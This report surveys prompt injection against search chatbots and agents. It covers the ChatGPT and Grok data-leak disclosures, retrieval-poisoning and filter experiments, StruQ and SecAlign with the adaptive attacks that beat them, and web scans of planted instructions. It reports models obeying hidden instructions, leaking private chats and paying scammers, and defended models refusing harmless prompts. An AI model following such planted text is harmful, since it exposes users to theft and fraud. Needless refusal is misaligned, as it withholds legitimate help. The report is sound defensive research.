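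The case of the link that submitted a prompt better supports coordinated disclosure. OpenAI rolled out a fix to 1 percent of users within a week, and on 30 April it told Tenable that everyone had it. On 6 May Tenable found that the problem remained. OpenAI asked Tenable for ideas two days later and was still working on the flaw in June. On 29 June Tenable warned that it would publish in two weeks, and on 10 July it set the date as 14 July. OpenAI replied the next day that it had improved the link check and added protection against automatic submission. The deadline may have sped up OpenAI's work, but the timeline doesn't show when that work was finished or include a retest of the second fix.

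Tenable rated each flaw separately, so its ratings understate how serious the flaws were in combination. Together they leaked a user's memories, although the flaw in the link check was of little use to an attacker who did not control ChatGPT, and fooling SearchGPT alone gave no access to private data.

In November Tenable reported that it had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws, but that several remained in ChatGPT 5. It demonstrated the attacks through blog comments and search on ChatGPT 5, but the memory attack only on the older version. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, is more favourable, reporting that OpenAI strengthened the link check around August 2025 and stopped the attacks he had demonstrated. Tenable does not date its tests of ChatGPT 5, so it may have run them before that change or used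 a route that the change missed.

### Repairing a channel and repairing a model

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why the company gave up on lists of trusted sites. A link to a reputable site can redirect the visitor anywhere, as Tenable's Bing links did. OpenAI now checks whether its own web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already seen that exact address in public. ChatGPT can open the link automatically if it passes this check; otherwise it tries another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

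In the museum example, the address ending in the woman's login code would fail this check because nobody has published it. The software can determine this without interpreting the planted page or guessing its author's intentions. The check is therefore the same general kind of fix as a parameterised query, though it blocks only one route for leaking data.

The check also still lets a little data leak. Rehberger points out that an attacker can assign a public page to each letter and digit, provided OpenAI's crawler has indexed all 36, and that a larger set of pages could carry more data per visit. With 1,000 indexed pages, each visit could stand for a three-digit number, so two visits would be enough for a six-digit login code. He suggests that ChatGPT refuse to open the same address twice in a session, which would hinder attacks that use a small set of pages but do little against those that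 use a large one. He also worries that some of OpenAI's developers may not use the check in new products, since the company's Mac and iPhone apps once lacked it.

Neither Rehberger nor OpenAI presents the check as a cure for prompt injection. OpenAI says the check does not guarantee that a page is free of misleading or harmful instructions. In one of Tenable's demonstrations, the attack added a malicious link to a blog summary for the user to click, but stole nothing automatically. A fraudulent camera recommendation does not need to send data anywhere either.

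OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) accepts that some attacks will persuade the model. It compares an assistant to a customer service worker whose employer trains them to spot liars but also limits the refunds they can issue. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack, reported by outside researchers, in which an email posing as routine staff business asked the assistant to submit an employee's details to an outside service. The attack worked in 50 percent of tests. OpenAI says most attacks it knows of now fail because its training makes the model refuse, but it gives no rate. When training fails, OpenAI relies on the link check and on asking the user.

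### Encrypted instructions for Grok

In August 2026 the security company Adversa AI disclosed a similar data theft from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes a user who asks Grok to summarise a web page. The page contains encrypted text, the key to it, and a request to decrypt it. Grok can run small programs, so it uses one to decrypt the text, which contains instructions to collect the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and messages from the conversation, put them into a web address, and open it. Grok did so without warning the user or asking for confirmation.

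A filter that scans pages for suspicious wording could not read the encrypted text, because filters do not normally run programs. Grok then opened an address that contained the user's private messages, and Adversa AI saw no sign of a check on where data could go. OpenAI's newer link check would probably have blocked that address, since it could not have been public beforehand.

Adversa AI argues that the method works partly because a model treats the output of its own program as more reliable than a web page. That fits what Ye and colleagues found about text that resembles a model's own reasoning, but Adversa AI reports no comparison with the same instructions in plain text or a simpler code. In 2023, Greshake got instructions past Bing's filter with Base64. Adversa AI acknowledges that a weaker encoding might work on some products, so the strong encryption may be unnecessary.

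The company also tried the technique on Google's Gemini, where it produced forbidden content. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Grok может слить хакерам ваши чаты* (2026), which relays a report by The Register, the technique could not steal data from Gemini because its programming tool had no direct access to outside websites. The comparison is imperfect, since Grok's data left through its browsing tool. But the Gemini result shows that an attacker can control a model's output and still be unable to send data out through one of its tools.

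Adversa AI recommends that companies building such assistants have them read untrusted pages in a separate context with no tools or passwords, and return only structured data, such as a price or a date. OpenAI had built the first half of this by separating SearchGPT from ChatGPT, but SearchGPT returned ordinary prose, which could include instructions to ChatGPT. A price field has very little room for such instructions, but a summary has to be prose, and the user had asked for a summary in the attacks on Comet and Grok and in several of those on ChatGPT.

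Adversa AI reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June 2026, directly and through its bug bounty programme. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix. Adversa AI wrote again on 4 and 10 August and got no answer. The attack still worked on 19 August, and Adversa AI published the next day, 78 days after its report. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) also described Grok as still leaking data at publication. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, declined to comment, according to RBC-Ukraine.

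xAI had disagreed with researchers about severity before. Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quotes Rehberger's account of several flaws he reported in 2024. xAI asked him questions for weeks and then closed every report as "Informational", a label for findings that need no fix. Rehberger gave this as his reason for publishing. Willison noted that Grok's system prompt already began with the user's name, Twitter handle and location, which meant that some private data was in the context before the user had typed anything.

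Adversa AI withheld the text of its attack. Arntz (2026), in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more*, attributes this to xAI's failure to act. Withholding the text probably stopped people from copying the attack from the post, but it would not have delayed a skilled attacker for long, because the post names the encryption method and explains how the stolen data is disguised as a key.

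Grok's users gained no visible protection from the 78-day wait. Once warned, they could at least stop asking Grok to summarise unfamiliar pages in conversations that contained anything private. Most of Adversa AI's advice, such as recording every tool an agent uses and watching for dangerous sequences, was for organisations that run their own agents. Adversa AI sells a product that does this, but people using Grok through its website could not install it.

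## Experiments on keeping planted pages out and making models ignore them

A planted page can harm a search chatbot's user only if the search adds the page's text to the model's context and the model then follows the injected instruction. Most demonstrations so far did not test whether the search would find the page, because the testers opened it themselves or told the chatbot where to look. Later experiments test the search and the model separately. Their results matter to the debate over publishing because a published attack is less dangerous if search engines leave such pages out or models ignore them.

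### How a search system scores a page

Many systems that supply documents to a language model search by meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The system compares the user's question with each document by calculating the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

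Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. The embedding model might turn the question about the Harwick Steam Museum's ticket price into (3, 4) and the museum's ticket page into (4, 3). The cosine is the product of the first numbers plus the product of the second numbers, all divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. Both vectors have a length of 5, so the score is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. The table gives invented scores for four texts.

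| Text | Vector | Score against the question |
|---|---|---|
| The museum's ticket page | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
| The museum's opening hours | (0, 5) | 0.80 |
| A review of the museum's café | (5, 0) | 0.60 |
| A bare instruction to AI models to distrust other sources | (4, −3) | 0.00 |

The system passes only the K highest-scoring texts to the model. If K is 2, the model receives the ticket page and the opening hours. The bare instruction would need a score above 0.80 to replace the opening hours. The score depends on what a text is about, so a malicious text can score as high as an honest one.

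### Getting injected text past the cut-off

Chang, Bao and colleagues measured how often injected text gets past such a cut-off in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026). They used 11 public document collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. For each collection, they took 100 ordinary questions, added one malicious text per question, and checked whether the system returned that text among its top five results.

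An injected instruction on its own never reached the top five in any collection. Chang and colleagues then put a short string of tokens in front of it, chosen by a program to raise the text's score for the user's question. With strings of five to ten tokens, the text reached the top five close to 100 percent of the time in seven of the collections. In two harder collections, strings of around 15 tokens usually got it there more than 80 percent of the time. Copying the user's question into the malicious text worked much less well, with a success rate of only about 20 percent in one of the harder collections.

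The strings cost between $0.21 and $0.76 per question in fees to the company that ran the embedding model. The attacker does not have to predict the user's exact words. When Chang and colleagues reworded the questions, the success rate fell by less than 10 percentage points in most collections.

Strong competition from genuine documents protected against the attack, but a larger collection gave no visible protection. Chang and colleagues measured competition by the score of the fifth-best genuine document, which the malicious text had to beat. In a medical collection where that score averaged about 0.64, the attack always succeeded. In the largest collection, the average was 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and as high as 0.82 for those where it failed. This fits the success of the BBC reporter's planted page about competitive hot-dog eating, a topic on which it probably had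 little competition.

The finding that plain injected text never ranks applies only to instructions with nothing relevant around them. Someone who can edit the museum's ticket page can add a sentence to text that already scores well. The GitHub page in the experiment by Nestaas and colleagues also ranked near the top before they added their footnote.

The high success rates may not carry over to web search. Chang and colleagues tested only systems that rank by embeddings, and they acknowledge that combining embeddings with other ranking methods, or ranking the results a second time, could weaken the attack. A web search engine can also consider which sites link to a page. The attacker also needs a good guess about the embedding model, since strings made for one small model worked against an OpenAI model only 10 percent of the time. The experiment is therefore closer to a company assistant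 that searches emails or internal documents than to ChatGPT search.

### Retrieved instructions that the model did not follow

Chang and colleagues also tested what an assistant did after retrieving the malicious text. They used a real archive of company emails and ten questions that its owner might ask. For each question, they added one malicious email and ran the test five times. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with strings that got the email into the top five results every time.

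| Aim of the malicious email | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Make the assistant give a fixed answer | 2% |
| Put a phishing link into an email the assistant sends | 66% |
| Send a phishing link to all the user's contacts | 92% |
| Run a program that steals login keys | 4% |
| Run the same program, with several cooperating assistants | 72% |

Retrieval alone is thus weak evidence of harm. GPT-4o nearly always ignored the instruction to give a fixed answer, while smaller open models in a simpler setup mostly followed a similar one. GPT-4o also rarely ran the program when a single assistant did all the work. With several assistants, one read the email and another ran the code. Chang and colleagues suggest that the second assistant accepted code from the first because it had never received the malicious email. Tenable exploited a similar separation between the two models inside ChatGPT.

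### Screening search results before the model reads them

If retrieval is the bottleneck, a search system could try to remove planted pages there. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, built a filter that gives every search result a risk score based on three measurements:

- *r*, how relevant the page is to the question
- *a*, how much it looks like search spam, for instance because it repeats keywords
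- *i*, how much its wording resembles an instruction

The filter also uses the products *ar* and *ir*, so that a suspicious feature can count differently on a highly relevant page. It multiplies each of the five values by a weight learned from examples, adds the results, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. A page that scores above about 0.974 never reaches the model. The system works down a ranked list of 100 candidates until it has accepted ten, so a lower-ranked page replaces each one it removes.

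Zhou and colleagues tested the filter on 5,183 scientific abstracts with 300 questions. They built four planted pages for each question, all using familiar search-spam tricks such as stuffing the title with keywords or copying most of a relevant abstract. With BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by matching words, 1,129 of the 1,200 planted pages (94 percent) reached the top ten without the filter and 190 (16 percent) with it. The filter cut the number by a similar proportion with two other ranking methods.

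The high starting figure supports the point about relevant pages. Chang and colleagues included the same set of abstracts among their 11 collections, and an instruction on its own never ranked in that set. Zhou and colleagues surrounded the instruction with relevant text and did not need optimised strings, though the two teams used different ranking methods and cut-offs.

The filter did little damage to ordinary searches. A standard measure of ranking quality, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.660 to 0.658. With BM25, the filter withheld 0.59 percent of harmless pages, slightly more than the 0.5 percent Zhou and colleagues had aimed for. Even at that low rate, most of the pages it withheld could be harmless, because planted pages may be rare. If one candidate in 10,000 were planted, the filter would remove about 59 harmless pages for every 10,000 it examined and would sometimes miss the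 planted one.

The defense was also worse at catching some kinds of instruction. Under one ranking method, half of the planted pages containing question-like requests about sentiment still got through. These requests look like ordinary writing, so they are hard to remove without also removing legitimate pages.

Zhou and colleagues then gave 104 of the planted pages to two small open models to test whether the filter prevented actual attacks. The filter removed the planted page in 83 cases. But even without it, they could not confirm that either model had followed an injected instruction, and four cases in each set of 104 remained unclear. Without confirmed successful attacks to prevent, the experiment can't show that the filter made anyone safer. The strict answer format may partly explain the lack of confirmed successes, since the models had to judge a scientific claim in no more than 128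 tokens, which left little room to carry out another task.

The chance that an attack succeeds is the chance that a planted page reaches the model multiplied by the chance that the model then obeys it. If the model obeyed one in ten of the planted pages that reached it, the filter would cut successful attacks from about 9.4 percent to 1.6 percent. This assumes that the model is as likely to obey the pages that get through the filter as the ones the filter removes. Attackers could also study the filter and write pages to get past it, which Zhou and colleagues did not test.

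### Separate channels for instructions and data

Other researchers have tried to make the model itself ignore instructions in retrieved text. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to an old weakness in payphones. The telephone network carried the caller's voice and its own control signals on the same line, and a 2,600-hertz tone signalled that the caller had hung up. A man known as Captain Crunch made free calls by producing that tone with a toy whistle from a cereal box. Engineers eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel so that callers could not imitate them with sound.

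StruQ gives a language model two inputs, one for the developer's instructions and one for data. For the museum question, the first would contain the request for a ticket price and the second the retrieved pages. A small program joins the two with reserved marker tokens and deletes anything in the data that imitates a marker, so an attacker can't forge the point where the data ends.

The model still receives a single stream and has to learn what the markers mean. Chen, Piet and colleagues trained it on ordinary examples and on examples whose data contained an extra instruction, which the model had to ignore to answer correctly. This is weaker than a parameterised query, because a StruQ model has only learned not to follow instructions in the data and could still do so.

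The training worked well against attacks written by hand, none of which succeeded more than 2 percent of the time. It was less reliable against attacks optimised by a program. Two such methods had each succeeded 97 percent of the time, and the training reduced one to 9 percent but the other only to 58 percent. Chen, Piet and colleagues wrote that StruQ was not yet fully secure.

### Training on good and bad answers

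Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), a second team with the same lead researcher, attribute part of this weakness in *SecAlign* to StruQ's training, which shows the model only the right answer. StruQ minimises −log *p*(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*), where *x* is an input that contains an injection, *y*<sub>w</sub> is the right answer and *p* is the probability the model gives to that answer. The formula does not include the answer the attacker wants.

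Suppose the museum's page gives a price of £12 and contains an injected instruction to say £4. The invented numbers below show how training could improve the model's score on StruQ's measure without making the model any safer.

| Answer | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| £12 | 50% | 70% |
| £4 | 20% | 20% |
| Anything else | 30% | 10% |

The quantity that StruQ minimises falls from 0.69 to 0.36, yet the attack still succeeds one time in five. SecAlign shows the model both answers and trains it to prefer £12 to £4, the answer that follows the injected instruction. This method is called preference optimisation. Developers commonly use it to make models polite or helpful, which requires collecting people's judgements about which answer is better. SecAlign doesn't need those judgements, because the answer that follows the injected instruction is always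 the worse one.

In the team's own tests on five models, the handwritten attacks never succeeded. The optimised attacks mostly succeeded less than 10 percent of the time, and less than a quarter as often as against StruQ. The models had seen only two simple kinds of attack in training. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues concluded that the defence "generalizes well against unknown and yet-to-come attacks".

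### Attackers who know the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) overturned that conclusion by testing 12 defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they have to beat. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their attackers revised each attack after seeing its result and tried again, sometimes many times. The original tests of most of the defences had found attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

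The adaptive attack succeeded against StruQ in every case tested. Against Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, it succeeded 96 percent of the time, compared with a previously reported 2 percent for a fixed list of attacks. The fixed list had measured only the model's resistance to existing attacks.

Filters that scan text for injections before the model reads it did little better. The adaptive attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90 percent of the time and past the fourth 71 percent of the time. Many of the successful attacks did not look like attempts to override anything, so a stricter filter would also have blocked more harmless text. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they stop some crude attacks.

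They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tests, the participants together found a successful attack every time, while an automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time. Some attackers can therefore succeed without a special algorithm if they are patient and can see the results of their attempts.

These experiments gave the attackers plenty of computing power and, in some cases, the filter's own confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be beaten, not how hard it was to beat, so their success rates do not predict how often an ordinary planted page would work. An old attack that a shop owner copies from the internet may well fail, but a criminal who can test versions on a private account is much closer to the attackers in the experiments.

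### What the defences had learned

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for these failures. They argue that models trained on examples of attacks learn to recognise superficial features of those examples, such as the injection's position or the words it contains. An attacker who avoids those features may then get through, and the models may refuse harmless text that has them.

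One experiment tested the effect of position by putting two harmless exam questions one after the other in the same prompt. A version of Meta's Llama 3 trained with StruQ refused the first question 6 percent of the time and the second 90 percent. Without StruQ, the model refused the second question only 4 percent of the time. SecAlign raised refusals of the second question from 4 to 34 percent on Llama 3 and from about 2 to 90 percent on another open model.

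Some of these refusals may be more reasonable than they seem, because StruQ teaches a model to ignore any extra task in the data, harmful or not, and a second question resembles an extra task. In a separate test that is easier to interpret, Li and colleagues added single words that often appear in attacks, such as "override", to harmless prompts. One such word could raise the rate of mistaken refusals by up to 50 percent, while comparable technical words had no such effect. Defended models also lost up to 40 percent of their accuracy on subjects outside the defence's training data.

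A search chatbot that avoided pages containing words common in attacks would reject some harmless pages and could still miss attacks that used other words. A page about computer administration may use the word "override", and a news report about prompt injection will contain many of the words that appear in attacks. Avoiding such pages would make the chatbot worse at explaining prompt injection to its users.

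### Limiting what a deceived assistant can do

Developers can also follow David C's advice and limit the damage a deceived model can do. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes Meta's proposed Agents Rule of Two, which extends his lethal trifecta to cover access to sensitive systems and actions that change anything. Under the rule, an assistant should have no more than two of these abilities within one session: reading strangers' text, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and sending data out or changing anything. A person should supervise any assistant that needs all three.

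Willison liked the proposal but objected that an assistant without access to private data could still do harm if it read strangers' text and could change things. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that an assistant without access to sensitive systems could change only things that do not matter to the user's security, such as a closed test environment.

OpenAI applied a similar idea to ChatGPT Atlas. In its logged-out mode, the assistant can use websites but not the user's accounts. The Reddit comment that Brave used against Comet would have achieved little in this mode, because the attack depended on the user being logged in to Gmail. Atlas also has a watch mode, which is supposed to pause the assistant on sensitive sites if the user looks away. Willison tried it on GitHub and on a bank's website, and the assistant kept working after he switched to another program.

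These limits work even when a model follows every instruction it reads, so they do not depend on the training methods that Nasr and colleagues defeated. They add little protection for plain answers, because a search chatbot with no accounts and no tools except search already satisfies the Rule of Two.

### Success rates in vendors' own tests

Some vendors publish injection results for more recent models than the academic teams tested. The results appear in system cards, the safety reports vendors release with new models. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. The table combines results for its Claude Opus models from the technology site VentureBeat and two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan is a security firm that runs injection tests.

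| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 0% over 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% within 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.8 | Later Gray Swan test | 5.5% within 15 attempts |
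| Opus 5 | Later Gray Swan test | 2.0% within 15 attempts |

The two Gray Swan tests differ, so only the last two rows allow a direct comparison between models, and they suggest a real improvement. The setting also matters a lot. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one environment, but most eventually succeeded in another.

Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If every attack on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7 percent chance of succeeding, about 38 percent of attackers would succeed within ten attempts and 99 percent within 100. The reported figures are lower, which suggests that some benchmark tasks were much harder to attack than others. Still, for an attacker who can practise privately, the success rate after 100 attempts matters more than the rate on the first.

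Added safeguards can help without changing the model. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0 percent of the time against the model alone and 1.4 percent of the time with improved safeguards. These percentages count individual attacks, so they can't be compared with the share of attackers who succeed at least once.

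The most striking result comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July. According to The Decoder, attacks succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". The scenarios were not a random sample of real attacks, and even if they had been, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent. Attackers will also now look for situations that the test left out.

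Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the document. However, without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models in the company's tests of agents. Injection resistance has also improved in cheaper models, according to Pogorelec's article on Claude Haiku 5.5, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026).

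Anthropic is hard to compare with its competitors. In a survey of safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published injection results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. Google had published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models, and OpenAI had published a single score for GPT-5.5, from a test of known attacks on connections to other services. That test has the same weakness as the fixed lists of attacks that made StruQ and SecAlign look secure.

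None of Anthropic's four categories covers the ordinary work of a search chatbot, such as choosing a camera based on several web pages. Caville and colleagues found that false claims can work better than instructions in that kind of task. A model with a near-perfect injection score may therefore still be misled by a shop that lies about its products.

### Whether vendors expect a solution

When OpenAI released Atlas in October 2025, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". In December the company admitted that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. The zero that Anthropic reported seven months later shows that one model resisted a particular set of attacks, so it does not contradict OpenAI's statement, which was about whether any defence could stop all attacks.

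Willison argues that stopping 99 percent of attacks is a failing grade in security, because a determined attacker will keep looking for the remaining 1 percent. He was more impressed by Stuckey's promise to detect new attacks quickly and block them. OpenAI runs ChatGPT centrally, so it can watch for an attack across all its users and stop it for everyone at once. A successful attack might then work only briefly, though the block would come too late for the first people it reached.

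## Injected instructions found on the open web

Researchers and testers wrote nearly all the attacks described so far. Since 2024, several teams have searched for instructions that other people put on websites for their own purposes, and have found thousands. Most are jokes, protests or attempts to drive off AI companies' web crawlers. A smaller number promote a product or a website, and very few try to steal money or data.

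### Kaspersky's search in 2024

Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, published an early search for injected instructions in 2024. Kaspersky's researchers used ordinary search engines to look for well-known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and also searched the company's own collections of scam pages and emails. They found just under a thousand pages with such wording but did not say how many were injections.

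The injections had four main uses. Job seekers asked AI screening tools to praise them. Businesses asked chatbots to recommend their products, and the homepage of one popular data-processing tool had an order in its code to recommend the tool "passionately". Artists and others told AI systems to leave their work alone. Social media users who suspected an account of being a bot replied with an order to drop its instructions and do something else, such as write a poem about tangerines. By that summer this order was so familiar that people also used it to insult human opponents.

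Kaspersky's researchers thought most of the protests were meant for human visitors, because they were in plain view. No spam email or scam page in the company's collections used an injection maliciously, so criminals had apparently not adopted the technique yet, at least not in the familiar wording.

### A count across 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a fourth researcher made a much larger count, published in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). They searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive that takes regular snapshots of the web. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website) and found 27,860 matches for 3,963 phrases. They checked the matches by hand and confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages. The rest, more than half, were false alarms such as tutorials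 and news articles.

About one page in 124,000 therefore contained an instruction that the search could detect. These pages came from only 285 hosts because many sites repeat the same line on every page.

The team then searched Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue computers connected to the internet, for pages with the same phrases. This brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The extra cases help to describe what people write in these instructions, but not how common the instructions are, because the team retrieved only pages that matched the phrases.

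| Aim of the instruction | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model, for instance by making it print random numbers | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Forbid the use of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose an AI visitor, for instance by asking for a code word | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override earlier instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
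| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive and the protection of content as defensive, but the two overlap heavily. Their counts for the two categories add up to 3,659 hosts, and the study covered only 2,042, so at least 1,617 hosts must appear in both. A single instruction can also have both aims. One typical notice tells the model to return random numbers and then sets terms for any company that trains on the site. Much of the "offensive" activity therefore looks like site owners trying to keep AI companies out.

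In the Common Crawl sample, site owners wrote 81 percent of the injected instructions. Another 18 percent came from material that others had supplied, such as job advertisements. Less than 2 percent came from visitors' comments, like the Reddit comment that Brave used against Comet, though Common Crawl contains little social media.

The promotional instructions are the most relevant to search chatbots. Of these, 1,040 on 35 hosts promoted a product or other content, and 542 on two hosts told the model to cite the page as a source. The 2024 recommendation experiments suggested that sellers would have good reason to inject instructions. By October 2025 few had done so in words that this search could find, but the search would have missed sellers who simply lied about their products.

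### How often models followed them

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions by asking 13 models to summarise the pages they came from. They gave each model every page in four formats, from plain text to the web server's full response, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6 percent.

The models followed the instruction 3.9 percent of the time when given plain text, and the smallest models did so 8 percent of the time. When the page's code was included, the rate across all models fell to 1.1 percent. The researchers suggest that the code reveals the text as hidden, while in plain text the instruction looks like any other sentence on the page. This matters for search chatbots because many of them work from extracted text.

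The rate was lowest, at 0.2 percent, with the full server response, but that figure is misleading, since a quarter of those runs produced an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model. About half of the instructions in the study were in HTTP headers, technical notes that a server sends along with a page and a browser does not display. Only the full response includes headers, so some of the runs with other formats may not have contained the instruction at all. A search chatbot that reads only the text of a page would probably never receive many of these instructions either.

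### Google's scan and Forcepoint's ten sites

In April 2026 Google published a scan of several Common Crawl snapshots. It searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each passage belonged on the page, and then had people review the results. The scan found pranks, harmless guidance for AI summaries, promotion, and attempts to keep AI readers away, including one site that tried to send them to a page that never finishes loading. It also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, most of which looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

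Google's most quoted figure is a 32 percent rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, and a rise from 25 cases to 33 would also be 32 percent. In October 2025 the academic study found 13 instructions to steal data and 157 to run harmful commands, the two kinds that Google calls malicious. If Google counted in a similar way, its rise may have started from a few hundred cases or fewer. The snapshots also vary in size, from two to three billion pages, and Google does not say whether it adjusted for that.

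The security company Forcepoint published the results of its own search the same week. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live sites that the company's monitoring had flagged for phrases like those Kaspersky used. One page told AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, another directed them to a donation link, and a third told them to delete files.

Sewani concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but he documents no victim and no agent that carried out an instruction. Some of the ten sites look fairly innocent. One has instructions for the model to credit the site's author and keep mentioning cows, and another has a request for a poem about corn. The page with a request for a secret key also contains the word "flag", the usual term for the hidden answer in a hacking contest.

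| Source | What the team searched | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securelist | Search engines, and Kaspersky's scam pages and emails | 2024 | Just under 1,000 pages with the wording, not all of them injections |
| Khodayari and colleagues | Half a Common Crawl snapshot, plus Censys and Shodan | October 2025 | 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages |
| Google | Several Common Crawl snapshots | November 2025 to February 2026 | Malicious cases up 32 percent, no counts |
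| Sewani | Live sites flagged by Forcepoint's monitoring | Published April 2026 | Ten sites |

The increase from the first row to the second does not show a trend, because a few searches by hand cannot be compared with a scan of a billion addresses. The results also overlap. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists the same $5,000 instruction, which Unit 42 had found on two sites.

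Unit 42 also found a scam page with an injection that served the scam, which Kaspersky had looked for without success. The page advertised "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments, and it contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve it. Another page impersonated a betting site and included footer text telling models that it was the only official one, which could affect a search chatbot's recommendations. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which an attack like the one on the ad checker had worked.

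### Buttons that ask a chatbot to remember a company

Businesses can also get instructions to a chatbot without waiting for it to read a page. Many websites now have a button marked "Summarize with AI", which opens the visitor's chatbot with a prompt already filled in. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some of these prompts also include instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the chatbot stores such an instruction in its memory, it can influence answers weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button.

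The model receives the prompt as the user's own message, so defences that rely on training models to distrust retrieved text do not apply. The link to ChatGPT that Tenable had reported the year before worked the same way.

Microsoft's researchers examined links to chatbots in email traffic over 60 days. They found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All 31 were real businesses rather than criminals, and one sold security products. Some companies only instructed the chatbot to remember them as a source to cite, while the boldest inserted a whole paragraph of advertising.

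The report shows that companies tried this, but not how well it worked. Microsoft does not give the number of clicks or the rate at which chatbots stored the request. It says that results varied between chatbots and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions on a biased recommendation, are hypothetical. The count of 31 is a minimum because it excludes any company whose links never appeared in those emails.

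Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, in particular the software package CiteMET, which adds such buttons to a website. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* names a second tool, AI Share URL Creator, which produces the links with a click. The tools' makers advertise them as a "growth hack" that helps a website establish itself in chatbots' memory, and a marketing department can use them without knowing what prompt injection is.

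### Two scams that combined search ranking with injection

In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described two campaigns designed to get web pages found by a search system and make its model follow instructions hidden in them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attackers first used search-spam techniques to push their sites up the results. They then hid instructions from human visitors by placing them off the edge of the screen or in the structured data that websites provide for search engines.

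The first site imitated the documentation for a Python library. It told AI agents working on a programming task that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and guided them through a payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The key was worthless. The attacker tried the same trick on human programmers, so the site would have been a scam even without the hidden text.

Zscaler tested its own agent on the site, using 26 different models. Four of them, or 15 percent, made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. An attack's chance of success could be higher or lower than that, because nobody knows how many of the agents now in use run on those four models. Zscaler also ran the test in a closed environment, and an ordinary agent may not have access to a wallet.

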